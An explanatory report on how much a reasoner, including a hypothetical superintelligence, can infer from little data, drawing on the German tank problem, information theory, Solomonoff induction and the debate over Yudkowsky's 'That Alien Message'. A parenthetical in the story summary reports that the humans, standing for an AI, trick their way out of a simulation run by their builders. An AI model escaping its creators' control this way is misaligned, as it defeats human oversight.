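# Inferring hidden facts from limited data: how much can be learned from little evidence

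## What it means for data to hold a hidden fact

In this report, a *hidden fact* is something true that the data does not state but that a reasoner may be able to infer from it. Astronomers infer a hidden fact when they locate an unseen planet from the irregular motion of a visible one, and codebreakers do so when they recover a message from a page of symbols.

Writers disagree about how far such inference can go. Some think that a capable enough reasoner, above all a superintelligence (a hypothetical mind far more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks), could learn a great deal from a few observations that look uninformative to everyone else. Others reply that the data limits what any reasoner can learn, however clever. The German tank problem, a wartime statistics problem small enough to work through in full, gives some support to both views.

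### A total from four serial numbers

Suppose a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on up to N, the total. The enemy wants to know N and captures four tanks at random, numbered 19, 40, 42 and 60. N must be at least 60, but how far above 60 should the estimate be?

The smaller numbers help to answer this. Between 1 and 60 there are 56 tanks that the enemy has not seen, and they lie in four gaps: 18 below the first capture, 20 between 19 and 40, one between 40 and 42, and 17 between 42 and 60. The average gap is 14. The stretch above 60 is one more gap of unknown length, and France (2026), in *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent*, argues that since nothing sets it apart from the others, the sensible guess is that it has the average length too. That gives 60 + 14 = 74. For k captured tanks with largest number m, the average gap is (m − k)/k, which is m/k − 1, so the estimate is

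m + m/k − 1.

Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021), in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, derive the same formula from the expected largest serial number. They count the ways of choosing k tanks out of N, find the share of those choices in which each possible m is the largest number, and use those shares to average m. The expected largest number is k(N + 1)/(k + 1). With 74 tanks and four captures, that is 4 × 75/5 = 60, the largest number the enemy saw. Setting the expected largest number equal to the observed one and solving for N gives the estimate.

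The formula is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero over many repetitions, and France notes that no other unbiased estimate has a smaller variance. With only four captures, though, the estimate is still rough. If the true total is 74, its standard deviation is about 15. For large totals the standard deviation is roughly N/k, so twenty captures would reduce it to about 5 per cent of N.

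The Allies did this during World War II. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes how the Economic Warfare Division of the American Embassy in London began studying the markings on captured German equipment in early 1943. After the war, the division's estimates of monthly tank production were compared with the records of Albert Speer's armaments ministry.

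| Month | Actual output (German records) | Estimate from serial numbers | Estimate by other Allied intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The estimates from serial numbers were off by 39 per cent in the first row, then by 10 and 4 per cent. The other method gave figures between four and a half and eight times the true ones. Clark and colleagues credit those figures to "spies", but the column gives the combined view of the American and British agencies in August 1942. According to Ruggles and Brodie, Allied intelligence at the time extrapolated from prewar output, and its secret reports and interrogations contradicted each other so much that an analyst could find support for any figure.

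The real work was messier than the textbook version because the chassis numbers did not run in an unbroken series. The analysts had about 1,200 of them, most from captured documents. A central authority had given each manufacturer bands of numbers, and a new model always started a new block of 100, which left gaps. The analysts detected this from the final digits. Among Mark II tanks, 42 per cent of the numbers fell in the lowest quarter of their block and only 10 per cent in the highest, so the factories were evidently leaving the tops of the blocks empty, and the analysts corrected for it. Later they found that gearboxes were numbered in one or two unbroken series, and from then on they could update an estimate using the markings on one or two new tanks.

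So the formula works only once somebody has figured out how the factory's products are numbered. That is part of the *background knowledge* the reasoner brings to the data, which also includes the method's assumptions. One such assumption is that items are captured at random, which was not true of an early sample of German tyres. Aircraft tyres made up almost 60 per cent of the sample but only 15 per cent of production, because many of the sampled tyres came from planes shot down over Britain. The analysts had to separate aircraft tyres from truck tyres before they could use the sample to describe the industry.

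### Priors, likelihood ratios and bits of evidence

The gap argument estimates the total number of tanks but does not show how strongly the four captured tanks count against other totals. *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (Simon, 2023) sets up the problem in a way that does. A reasoner starts with a *prior*, the probability given to each hypothesis (here, each possible total) before seeing the data. If there are n tanks, the probability of capturing these four in this order is 1 divided by n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) when n is at least 60, and zero when n is smaller. Above that minimum, a larger total makes this particular capture less likely because there are more possible captures.

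The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. For a total of 74 tanks against 1,000, it is about 36,000. Under Bayes' rule, the prior odds are multiplied by this ratio, so an analyst who initially thought 1,000 tanks ten times as probable as 74 should now favour 74 by about 3,600 to 1.

One *bit of evidence* doubles the odds of a hypothesis, two bits multiply them by 4, three bits by 8 and ten bits by 1,024. The ratio of 36,000 is a little over 15 bits. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Bayes' rule*, points out that the unit is convenient because taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so a reasoner can add up the bits from successive observations. In the tank example, each captured number up to 60 adds about one bit in favor of 74 tanks over 148, so three captures multiply the odds by roughly 8 and four by roughly 17.

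Ordinary events can provide large amounts of evidence. Mark Xu gives the example of telling someone his name. The prior odds that a stranger has that name are, generously, one to a million, but after hearing it the listener would probably bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence shows the same name. Those two words therefore provide a likelihood ratio of 20 million, or about 24 bits of evidence. Several readers objected that the calculation hides the possibility of a lie, which matters for the discussion below.

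Strong evidence against one hypothesis can leave plenty of others standing. Taken singly, the total that makes the four captures most probable is 60 itself, by a factor of 2.4 over 74. But an analyst who gave all totals equal prior probability should put only one chance in twenty on exactly 60. The odds are about even that the total is above 75, and there is still one chance in twenty that it is above 158. A different prior would shift these figures, though Simon notes that its influence generally fades as captures accumulate. (Where priors ought to come from is a separate problem; Solomonoff induction, which favours hypotheses that a short computer program can express, is one proposed answer.)

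### Entropy, mutual information and two limits

Likelihood ratios compare hypotheses once the data is in. Information theory uses entropy to measure beforehand how much a kind of data is likely to teach. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) defines the *entropy* of an uncertain quantity as the average of log₂(1/p) over its possible values, where p is the probability of each value. If the values are equally probable, the entropy is the base-2 logarithm of the number of values, so a total equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 1,000 has an entropy of just under 10 bits. *Mutual information* is the average number of bits by which seeing the data reduces uncertainty about the hidden fact. It equals the entropy of the fact minus the average entropy that remains once the data is known.

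For the analyst who starts with those 1,000 equally probable totals, four captures have a mutual information with the total of about 2.2 bits. This figure and the 15 bits of evidence against 1,000 tanks measure different things, though they share a unit. A commenter under LessWrong's *how much evidence does it take* compares the bit to the joule, which is also used for several kinds of quantity. The 15 bits come from comparing two particular totals, while the 2.2 bits take in all the possible totals, dozens of which remain plausible, close to one another, after any four captures.

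The entropy of the data is still larger. The four serial numbers, as an unordered set, have about 32 bits of entropy, and nearly 30 of those reflect only which tanks happened to break down or take the wrong road. Most of the information in a data set is usually irrelevant to the question someone is using it to answer.

The first limit is that *the expected information about a fact cannot exceed the entropy of the data*. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals the entropy of the data minus the entropy the data would still have for somebody who already knew the fact. The second entropy cannot be negative, so the difference cannot exceed the first. A yes-or-no answer therefore yields at most one bit on average, whatever the question and whoever hears the answer.

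This is an expected value, so a single observation can provide much more or less information. For example, an alarm that sounds on one day in a thousand has an entropy of about a hundredth of a bit, because silence is expected on nearly every day, but on the day it sounds it can provide about ten bits. Grünwald and Vitányi show that a particular outcome may even leave a reasoner more uncertain than before, as when an analyst who was nearly sure of 50 tanks sees the number 60. Averaged over all possible outcomes, however, an observation never increases uncertainty.

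The second limit, the *data-processing inequality*, is that no calculation performed on the data can increase the data's mutual information with the fact. A calculation that gives every possible data set its own output only renames the data sets, while one that sends several data sets to the same output loses the differences between them. Neither adds information about the fact, even if the calculation includes random steps.

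Data can sometimes be summarized without losing any information about the hidden fact. The summary "four tanks, largest number 60" fits 32,509 different sets of serial numbers, but they all give the same evidence about the total, so the summary is as useful as the full list for estimating it. Keeping only the smallest number would lose most of that evidence.

Under the inequality, data can still be combined with other information, as wartime analysts constantly did. Shortly before D-Day, the Allies had two captured Panther tanks. Each had 48 rubber-tyred wheels, and each tyre showed the number of the mould used to make it. For one maker, the highest mould number was 77 and the numbers were about three apart, so the analysts estimated that there were about 80 moulds, using the same reasoning as for the tanks. The tyres didn't show how many tyres a mould could produce in a month, but British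 manufacturers knew, and with their help the analysts estimated production at 270 Panthers a month for February 1944. Ruggles and Brodie give the true figure as 276.

Data contains no information about a fact if the two are statistically independent, and the same team faced a case close to this with the V-1 flying bomb. The numbering of the finished bombs was too complicated to analyze from the small sample, so the analysts worked from components such as fuel controls. They estimated that Germany had built 13,000 bombs by the first launch against England, close to the true number of about 12,000. Then a shortage of sheet metal slowed assembly while component production continued. For June and July 1944, the analysts estimated 18,000 bombs, but Germany had probably completed no more than 6,000.

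By then component numbers had little correlation with finished bombs, so a better analysis of them would have improved the estimate of fuel controls rather than bombs. The analysts knew that their figure clashed with the observed rate of launches but found no satisfactory explanation during the war. The shortage therefore seems to have been outside their *hypothesis space*, the set of explanations that a reasoner can consider.

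### Facts that more data cannot settle

More captures would have improved the tank estimate. The total is *identifiable*, meaning that different totals would produce different patterns of data, so enough data could settle it. Some facts are not identifiable, and collecting more data of the same kind cannot settle them.

The standard example concerns cause and effect. Take two quantities X and Y, both with average 0 and variance 1, and two models of how they are related. In the first, X causes Y: nature draws X from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and sets Y to 0.8 times X plus independent Gaussian noise with variance 0.36. In the second, Y causes X, with the same numbers the other way round. Both models imply averages of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Those figures determine a joint Gaussian distribution completely. So every possible pair of measurements is exactly as probable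 under one model as under the other, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a billion pairs supply zero bits about which way the causation runs. The reasoner ends with the odds it started with. (A third model, in which some unseen quantity drives both, can fit equally well.)

An experiment can distinguish the two models. Suppose the experimenter forces X to be 2, overriding whatever normally sets it. Y will then average 1.6 if X causes Y, but will still average 0 if Y causes X, because changing X would have no effect on Y. Each trial provides on average about two bits of evidence if X is the cause and nearly six if Y is, so ten trials would ordinarily be plenty. The intervention makes this possible by producing a new kind of data, whose distribution, unlike that of the old data, differs between the two models.

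The two directions fit equally well in this example only because the noise is Gaussian. If we fit the equation backwards to Gaussian data, the leftover noise is independent of the supposed cause, just as it would be if the direction were right. With almost any other shape of noise, the leftover noise is uncorrelated with the supposed cause but still depends on it. A large enough passive sample will then expose the wrong direction, provided the relation is linear and no unseen quantity drives both variables. Whether a fact is identifiable therefore depends partly on what the reasoner is entitled to assume. Knowing that X always happens before Y, for example, would also identify the direction.

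Identifiability can also fail only partly. Marcello Herreshoff, replying to Xu, imagined that one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfect forgery of a randomly chosen victim's driving licence. Inspecting the licence takes an observer from no idea who someone is to 99.9 per cent confidence, but no further, because a perfect forgery looks the same as a real licence under any magnification. Herreshoff concluded that the last stretch towards certainty is often much harder than the first. This seems right, and the figure of 24 bits somewhat obscures it.

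### What is recorded, what can be extracted, what gets noticed

A reasoner may fail to find a fact even when the data holds it, and the tyres are the clearest case. British experts had collected markings from about 2,000 German tyres and used them mainly to identify the manufacturers, whose names were written on the rubber in plain letters. Every tyre also had a serial number and a two-letter date code. The British had made some attempts to interpret these but were short of staff, and they let a few American analysts try.

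The analysts guessed that one letter stood for the month and the other for the year, and that the month letter would be the one with twelve variants. Where a maker numbered its tyres in one rising series, sorting them by number put the month letters in order. Dunlop's spelled "Dunlop Arbeit" backwards. Continental's were a scrambled version of "Braunschweig", which the analysts thought too obscure to be true until a larger sample left no alternative. They could then work out monthly production from the dates and serial numbers. Their July 1944 study estimated 175,500 tyres a month for early 1943, and the German average for that year was 186,100. Other intelligence methods had given estimates between 900,000 and 1.2 million.

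How much a reasoner can learn from data depends heavily on what else it knows. When a V-2 rocket came down in Sweden, the Allies flew the pieces to England, where analysts found a small inspector's stamp, number 109, on the mouth of the exhaust. Even a brilliant analyst could not have identified the maker from the stamp alone. But the Allies' files showed the same stamp on heavy shells with the maker's code "aux", other stamps on other "aux" ammunition, and some of those other stamps on older ammunition marked "P*", from before the Germans introduced codes. Polte, in Magdeburg, had been the only maker of certain "P*" shells, so the analysts concluded that it had also made the rocket part. The Allies confirmed this after the war.

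Sometimes the data don't contain the fact at all. Estimates of German assault guns for 1942 and 1943 were 71 and 62 per cent too low, largely because the men collecting markings in the field had neglected that kind of vehicle. Ruggles and Brodie mention one collector who had a reputation for favouring Panther tanks. A separate estimate, made at the same time from markings on the guns themselves, was at the right level, but the division did not adopt it.

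It helps to distinguish three quantities. The first is what the data records about the fact, which mutual information measures and no later reasoning can increase. The second is what a given reasoner can extract with its background knowledge, hypothesis space and computing power, which can be far less. According to LessWrong's *Amount of Evidence*, a hypothetical Bayesian superintelligence could in principle work out how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis, but in practice "the true math is usually intractable". Information theorists use the term "usable information" for what a reasoner with limited computing power can extract. The third is what a casual observer notices, such as the name on the tyre.

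The dispute about little evidence is over how much more the data holds than expert analysts already extract from it. Someone who expects a superintelligence to learn a great deal from very little thinks that even expert human analysts still miss much of what is there, as if they had read only the name on the tyre. A sceptic thinks that on many questions they are already close to what the data records, and that further effort would fail as the V-1 estimate did. The surprise of a past inference can't settle the matter, because it shows only how far the inference went beyond what people had noticed. Settling it takes an independent record of the truth, which the Allies had once they could read Speer's files.

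## The alien message and the falling apple

The best-known argument that a mind could learn a great deal from very little evidence comes from a short story, *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008). It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on our scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars begin to change, about one per second, each becoming either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. The changes appear synchronized only from Earth. Astronomers record the sequence as a string of bits, and most of the world's best minds start working on it.

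### What the scientists get from the grids

The first patterns show up within two minutes. When the scientists cut the string into groups of 32 bits, the second group differs from the first in only 7 places and the third from the second in 9. Two random groups would differ in about 16 places, and in 7 or fewer only about once in a thousand tries. After about four and a half hours, the string starts roughly repeating itself at bit 16,385, where the 513th group begins. That suggests a grid with 512 cells per row and 32 bits per cell. The stars stop after about a month and a half, having filled 256 rows. The message is 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte.

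Neighbouring cells in the grid resemble each other, as they would in a picture. But cells side by side are more alike than cells one above the other, which would not happen in an ordinary picture on a square grid. The scientists also find an unusual code that turns each quarter of a cell into a number from −64 to 191 and makes neighbouring cells as similar as possible. After years of work, they are left with two theories. In one, the grid is a flat image of objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another. In the other, it is a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change step by step under a fixed rule about their neighbours.

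With so much time and so many theorists, somebody could fit a theory to almost anything. The scientists guard against this by finding brilliant students who have never seen the message and showing them only the first 32 rows. The students form a theory, and the scientists test it on the other 224 rows. Everyone ignores the elaborate models that theorists have fitted to the whole grid.

Ten years later a second grid arrives. Within 128 bits, which is four cells, it is clear that this grid fits small movements of the objects in the five-dimensional space and looks nothing like the next step of any leading automaton. Physicists now have changes of position to work with, and one group that looks only at the first 32 rows finds equations that predict the rest well. The third grid, after another ten years, adds information about acceleration and forces a major revision of those equations. The fourth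 adds little, because rates of change beyond acceleration seem not to matter in this physics, and the fifth, sixth and seventh look much as the scientists expect. (In the end humanity works out that it lives in a simulation run by slow and rather dim aliens, and tricks its way out. The humans stand for an AI and the aliens for the people who built it.)

Yudkowsky decided what his scientists would find, so their success is not evidence that real scientists would do as well. The story is more useful for showing the steps involved. Its scientists apply statistics, geometry and long experience with physics to the message, they have ten years for each grid, and the senders seem to want them to succeed.

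### The claim, and the limit that Yudkowsky accepts

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his sensory data efficiently. He claims that a Bayesian superintelligence watching through a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time, by the third frame of a falling apple. The theory would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", perhaps ranked below Newtonian mechanics. He adds that the first frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

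Yudkowsky gives two reasons. He thinks the physics of our universe is not very complicated in an absolute sense, and he notes that mathematicians often develop a theory before anyone needs it, as Bernhard Riemann did with the geometry that Einstein later used. He thinks our own civilization would also come up with general relativity if it had ten years to analyze each frame.

He also accepts that data limits inference, writing that each new bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. If every hypothesis makes a definite prediction and those predicting a 1 hold a share p of the probability, then a 1 eliminates 1 − p and a 0 eliminates p. The expected share eliminated is therefore 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. He also accepts that a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit carries no information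 about a quantity with which it has no correlation. He objects to the assumption that a limit must lie close to what humans already manage. He compares this to a supernova, whose power output is also limited, but not enough for a flame-retardant suit to help anyone standing nearby.

### Solomonoff induction

The limit he has in mind is that of Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It applies Bayes' rule to every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, describes how it works. The data is a string of bits x, and the task is to predict the next bit. Take a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program, and consider all the programs whose output begins with x. Each program gets the weight 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits. This is the chance of producing the program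 by tossing a coin for every bit, so a program ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. The prior probability of the data is the sum of these weights,

λ(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ,

and the probability that the next bit is 1 is λ(x1)/λ(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. After ten zeros, for instance, a program that prints zeros forever will normally be shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones, so the method favours another zero.

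The method makes few mistakes. Suppose that a program K bits long produces the data. The total weight of all programs starts at 1 or less. Whenever the method predicts the wrong bit, the programs that predicted that bit hold at least half of the remaining weight, and they now drop out, so the total at least halves. The true program never drops out, so the total can't fall below 2^−K. The method therefore makes at most K mistakes, however long the data goes on. The smallest such K is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the sequence, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives this bound for any sequence that a computer could generate without random steps. For data with a random element, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives a similar bound on the squared differences between the method's probabilities and the true ones. Their expected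 sum over all predictions is at most K ln 2 plus a constant, where K is now the complexity of the true probability distribution.

If a program of 10,000 bits could generate everything an observer sees, an ideal reasoner would make at most 10,000 mistakes in a lifetime of watching. A single photograph holds millions of bits, which helps explain why Yudkowsky expects fast learning. But the bound limits only mistakes in predicting data, and a reasoner can predict well without finding the true laws. For example, someone who knows only that apples fall with constant acceleration will predict the next frame as well as Einstein would.

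The method also depends on the choice of machine, which amounts to a choice of programming language. Neth points out that on a sufficiently odd machine, "ten zeros, then ones" has the shorter program, so the method would predict a one. Defenders answer that any machine can imitate any other using a translation program. Changing the machine therefore changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant, and reasoners who start with different machines eventually agree. But Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff induction* that for a particular string the difference between two machines can be arbitrarily large. Rathmanner and Hutter, who think the method essentially solves the problem of induction, accept that the choice matters when there is little data. This bears on Yudkowsky's claim that physics is simple in an absolute sense. A translator between two ordinary programming languages would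 probably be much longer than the difference in length between Newton's theory and Einstein's, so the choice of machine could decide which theory ranks higher.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, based on a 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose a computer program could, like Solomonoff induction, eventually learn to predict every sequence that computers can generate. We could then build a new sequence by running the program at each step and adding whichever bit the program gives the lower probability. A computer can generate this sequence by running the program, but the program never learns to predict it, so no such program can exist.

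Computers can approximate the method, but its guarantees do not carry over to the approximations. Neth shows that approximations based on different machines may never agree. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves the stronger result that an approximation can be as close to the ideal as one likes on average and still accumulate errors that grow exponentially with the complexity of the environment, whereas the ideal method's errors grow only in proportion to it. The proof uses an approximation whose predictions differ from the ideal method's only after histories to which the ideal method assigns very low probability, so the average hardly changes. It then uses an environment in which one of those histories is certain to occur. This is a worst case, and a real system might do much better. Still, the performance of Solomonoff induction is weak evidence about what a superintelligence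 could do, because every superintelligence would have to be an approximation.

### What three frames record

Suppose the webcam takes 30 frames a second and somebody drops the apple at the moment of the first. By the second frame it has fallen 5.4 mm and by the third 21.8 mm. It moved 5.4 mm in the first interval and 16.4 mm in the second, and the difference, about 11 mm, is all that three positions reveal about acceleration. Dividing it by the square of the interval gives 9.8 metres per second squared. (The reasoner would have to know the frame rate and the size of the apple to get that figure, since the camera records only pixels.)

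A quadratic curve can fit any three points at different times exactly, so testing whether the acceleration is constant takes at least four frames. The estimate of the acceleration is also rough, with a standard error of about 11 per cent if a pixel covers 1 mm and each position is accurate to half a pixel.

Newton's law of gravity predicts, more specifically, that the pull weakens with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre. Near the ground, it weakens by about 3 parts in 10 million per metre of height. This shifts the apple by about 0.025 nanometres over three frames, less than the width of an atom, and by only about 50 nanometres over a fall of one metre. General relativity's corrections to Newton's theory at the Earth's surface are smaller still, roughly one part in a billion. The apple's motion therefore gives a likelihood ratio of effectively 1 between constant acceleration,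 Newton's gravity and Einstein's.

### titotal's objections

The most detailed rebuttal came in 2023 from titotal, a pseudonymous blogger with a doctorate in computational physics. He grants that a first image would rule out a vast number of possible worlds. A second, with the apple slightly rotated, might reveal a solid, three-dimensional object, and a third might suggest acceleration. But later frames quickly add less and less because each is so similar to the one before. A better camera may not help either, since, he notes, a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records little more than a Game Boy camera would.

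His main objection is that too many other explanations fit. The frames show an apple speeding up towards the ground, and nothing in them connects this with mass. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might exert a constant force on everything. Objects might carry some unseen property like electric charge, or they might simply speed up whenever nothing stops them. (The spaceship is an awkward example for him, since Einstein's route to general relativity began with the thought that nobody in a closed room could tell it from gravity.)

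To explain the fall by Newton's law, the reasoner must also assume an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in view, with its centre millions of times farther away. titotal thinks that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations, counts heavily against this. Some readers replied that a reasoner would naturally suppose the world extends beyond the picture. Solomonoff's measure of simplicity partly supports their reply, since it penalizes the length of a number's description rather than its size, and "10 to the power 25" is short. But the unseen planet predicts these frames no better than a rule of constant acceleration does, so the frames provide no evidence to offset even a small penalty.

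A webcam also could not detect the attraction between two apples. titotal considers apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart, and gives their acceleration as 2 × 10⁻¹² m/s². That is roughly the force in newtons. He forgot to divide it by the mass, which gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². Alone in empty space, the apples would meet in about 30 hours, not the five days he gives, and each would move 1.3 nanometres in the first ten seconds, not his figure of about a tenth of a nanometre. His conclusion still holds, because a webcam pixel covers hundreds of thousands of times the corrected distance, and by his estimate a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of 0.02 newtons, billions of times the attraction.

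The blade of grass has a similar problem. titotal points out that the reasoner knows neither the density of the grass nor what keeps it upright. The shape of a bent blade depends on the ratio of its weight to its stiffness, so doubling both gravity and stiffness would leave the photograph unchanged. The strength of gravity is therefore not identifiable from the photograph.

titotal then reveals that the two pictures in his own post, an apple and a patch of grass, are computer graphics, and that the software behind them contains neither Newtonian gravity nor general relativity. Nobody could correctly infer from these pictures that the world which produced them obeys Einstein's equations. One reader objected that artists had copied the apple and the grass from a world that does, so even a simulated picture carries some trace of it. That seems true, but the trace would be very faint.

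Discovering physical laws takes observations suited to the purpose, titotal concludes. To measure the attraction between heavy balls in the eighteenth century, Henry Cavendish needed a specially built balance and an enclosure to keep out the slightest draught. The observations that favoured Einstein over Newton came from astronomy. A superintelligence could learn from such experiments much faster than humans did, titotal writes, but it would still need them.

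These arguments count against a stronger claim than the story makes. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that a superintelligence would give Newtonian gravity a high probability after three frames, and general relativity a fairly high one after one frame of an apple and one of grass. Yudkowsky's text gives some support for the first part, since he suggests that Newtonian mechanics might be the dominant hypothesis, but he says only that the superintelligence would consider general relativity. titotal acknowledges this weaker reading but finds it uninteresting, because a monkey at a typewriter could also write down the equations.

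On the weaker reading, Yudkowsky may well be right. The claim is trivial for an ideal reasoner, because Solomonoff induction considers every computable theory before the first frame arrives. For a mind that could exist, the claim amounts to a prediction that the mind would work out the geometry of curved space and think of applying it to gravity. A superintelligence might do that, but seeing the apple fall would help very little.

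### Short laws, large pictures

Several readers defended Yudkowsky by arguing that the fall is the least informative part of the video. They pointed to the apple's shading and soft shadows, the refraction of light in drops of water on its skin, and the coloured fringes that the lens leaves along the edges. One reader suggested that the behaviour of light could lead to James Clerk Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, and from there to relativity. titotal replied that a webcam records only three totals for each pixel, taken through red, green and blue filters, rather than a spectrum, and that the reasoner doesn't know what the filters let through. Others thought that a sensitive enough camera might pick up the dark lines that hydrogen leaves in sunlight, though an ordinary one would not.

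Another argument is that the pictures contain plenty of data to pick out the laws of physics. One reader guessed that a program for general relativity or quantum field theory would take less than a kilobyte. An uncompressed high-definition frame is about six megabytes. But only some of that data helps to distinguish between candidate laws. If the program for general relativity is 1,000 bits longer than a rival that produces the same pixels, more frames won't reduce that disadvantage.

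Besides the laws of physics, a program that predicts pixels has to describe the camera and its file format, the apple, the lighting, the planet and the position of each. These descriptions would take up most of the program's length, and Solomonoff induction penalizes that length just as it does the length of the laws. One critic therefore expected it to prefer programs with more complicated physics and a simpler link between the physics and the image. A defender guessed that the link would take a hundred or a thousand components, each about as complex as Newtonian mechanics, which would still fit into a few megabytes. He thought it plausible that a gigabyte of video showing an apple falling in a forest would be enough. Neither of them calculated anything, and the defender said that a proper estimate would take more work than he could justify. His guess is more credible than the original claim,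 but it relies on much more data, since a gigabyte of compressed video would run for minutes at least and would show a whole forest as well as the apple.

One reader questioned whether Newton's theory is simpler. Einstein's equations are compact when written in the mathematics of curved spaces, and a mind used to that mathematics might find them more natural. titotal eventually granted that general relativity might be simpler for someone who knew everything Einstein did, including Maxwell's equations and the evidence that the speed of light is constant, but denied that it would be simpler for a mind that had seen only three pictures.

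### Where the background knowledge comes from

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist, objects to the idea of a superintelligence that knows nothing about the world. It agrees with titotal that the frames hold too little information, but argues that even if they held enough, no system would come close to extracting it all. Data can determine an answer that nobody has time to compute. For example, a map determines the shortest route through a few hundred cities, but checking every route would take longer than the age of the universe.

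He argues that the same must be true of discovering gravity, since this takes a series of steps, each building on earlier ones. A system that seems to skip steps is reusing knowledge it already had. Some of this knowledge may lie in the system's design as *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learning system to favour some hypotheses over others. For example, engineers long built image-recognition networks that slide a small window across the picture, so that shifting an object a few pixels does not change the result. The designers already knew that moving an object does not change what it is, so the network did not have to learn this. In an extreme case, a randomly initialized network might by luck match a fully trained one without having learned anything, but nobody can count on that. In practice the knowledge has to come from a designer, from training or, in animals, from evolution.

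Yudkowsky anticipates part of this. He writes that even minds that had never seen a three-dimensional world projected onto a flat surface would think of the possibility, because their mathematicians would have invented vector spaces and projections anyway. So mathematics could replace some of what we learn from experience, but hardly all of it, since mathematics describes endless possible worlds and the reasoner still has to decide which to examine first.

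The argument from steps is plausible but not conclusive. Its author admits that he does not know how many steps it takes to discover gravity, and that the number may be small. His argument also concerns a mind that starts from nothing, whereas systems that learn from human writing start with an enormous amount of background knowledge. Their training text usually covers general relativity, which makes it hard to test whether they could discover it themselves.

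In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly objects more broadly to "thinkism", his word for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could work out how the human body functions by reading all the existing scientific literature and thinking about it. Experiments on living cells take days, months or years, and thinking doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. Simulations can run faster than the things they simulate, but only because they leave something out, and somebody then has to check them against the real process, which runs at its own speed. He writes that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider.

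Kelly is right that some facts are missing from the existing data, as they were when the Allies tried to count flying bombs from fuel controls. But he goes too far in saying that cleverer physicists would learn nothing without new equipment. The British had the serial numbers on German tyres for some time before anybody used them to estimate production, and Einstein's theory explained a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. Kelly offers no evidence on how much more could be learned in this way from the existing scientific literature.

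### A small trial

In June 2022 a member of the discussion forum LessWrong posted *Contest: An Alien Message*, asking readers to imagine that a friend at NASA had sent them a mysterious file. Readers had about two weeks to describe the process that had generated it, ideally by writing a short program that reproduced the file, and they could work together. The organizer wanted evidence on whether minds with limited computing power could do anything like what the scientists do in Yudkowsky's story.

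The file was 16,760 bytes long. One participant read it in eight-byte blocks, using the standard computer format for decimal numbers. This gave 2,095 numbers, all between −4 and 4.2, and many of the early ones were suspiciously simple, such as the first three, 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5. Participants noticed that a number was often followed by its negative, and that each number seemed to depend on one about 73 per cent as far along the list (the 1,000th on roughly the 730th, for example). The eventual solver saw that some numbers were half of an earlier one and found the rest of the rule by experimenting.

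The rule starts with the list 1.3, 2.1, −0.5 and works along it, appending new numbers. At each step it takes the next two numbers, a and b. If either is greater than 2 or less than −2, it appends a/2 and moves forward one place. Otherwise it appends ab + 1, a − b and b − a, and moves forward two places. Since 2.1 is greater than 2, the first two steps append 0.65 and 1.05. The third takes −0.5 and 0.65 and appends 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15.

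The solver's program was under 500 characters and reproduced the file exactly. An ordinary zip program had reduced the file only to about 10,000 bytes, so general-purpose compression had failed to capture most of its structure. The solution took two days. The organizer, who had thought the puzzle fairly tricky, counted the result as evidence that intelligence can make sense of strange but structured data.

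The point is fair, but the contest was much easier than the problem in the story. The file used a standard human format, which disappointed a participant who had earlier doubted whether anybody could decode a truly unfamiliar one. The file also contained no noise and recorded every step of the process, whereas a webcam records only a small part of the world. The participants knew from the rules that a short description of the data probably existed. The organizer later called the challenge a little too easy and regretted the choice of format.

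The solution was also just a rule for generating numbers, and the numbers did not represent anything. In the discussion that led to the contest, one reader had described a megabyte of readings from real equipment. Software can easily compress such a file, but a pattern in it might come from a temperature sensor, a distance sensor or two sensors measuring the same thing, and the file does not show which. Prior knowledge of the world can help. In June 2024 an American father and daughter, Ken and Keli Chaffin, decoded a simulated alien signal from an art project described on the European Space Agency's website. The answer was an image of five amino acids, which means something only to people who know some chemistry.

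A short program can also be very hard to find. The organizer said that output from a cryptographic random-number generator would have made the contest nearly impossible, even though such a generator can be a short program. A follow-up puzzle, *Challenge: A Much More Alien Message*, used a program about as short as the first solution, but one that took nearly ten minutes to run on its author's laptop. Testing a single guess could take a participant that long.

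## Neptune, Vulcan and the orbit of Mercury

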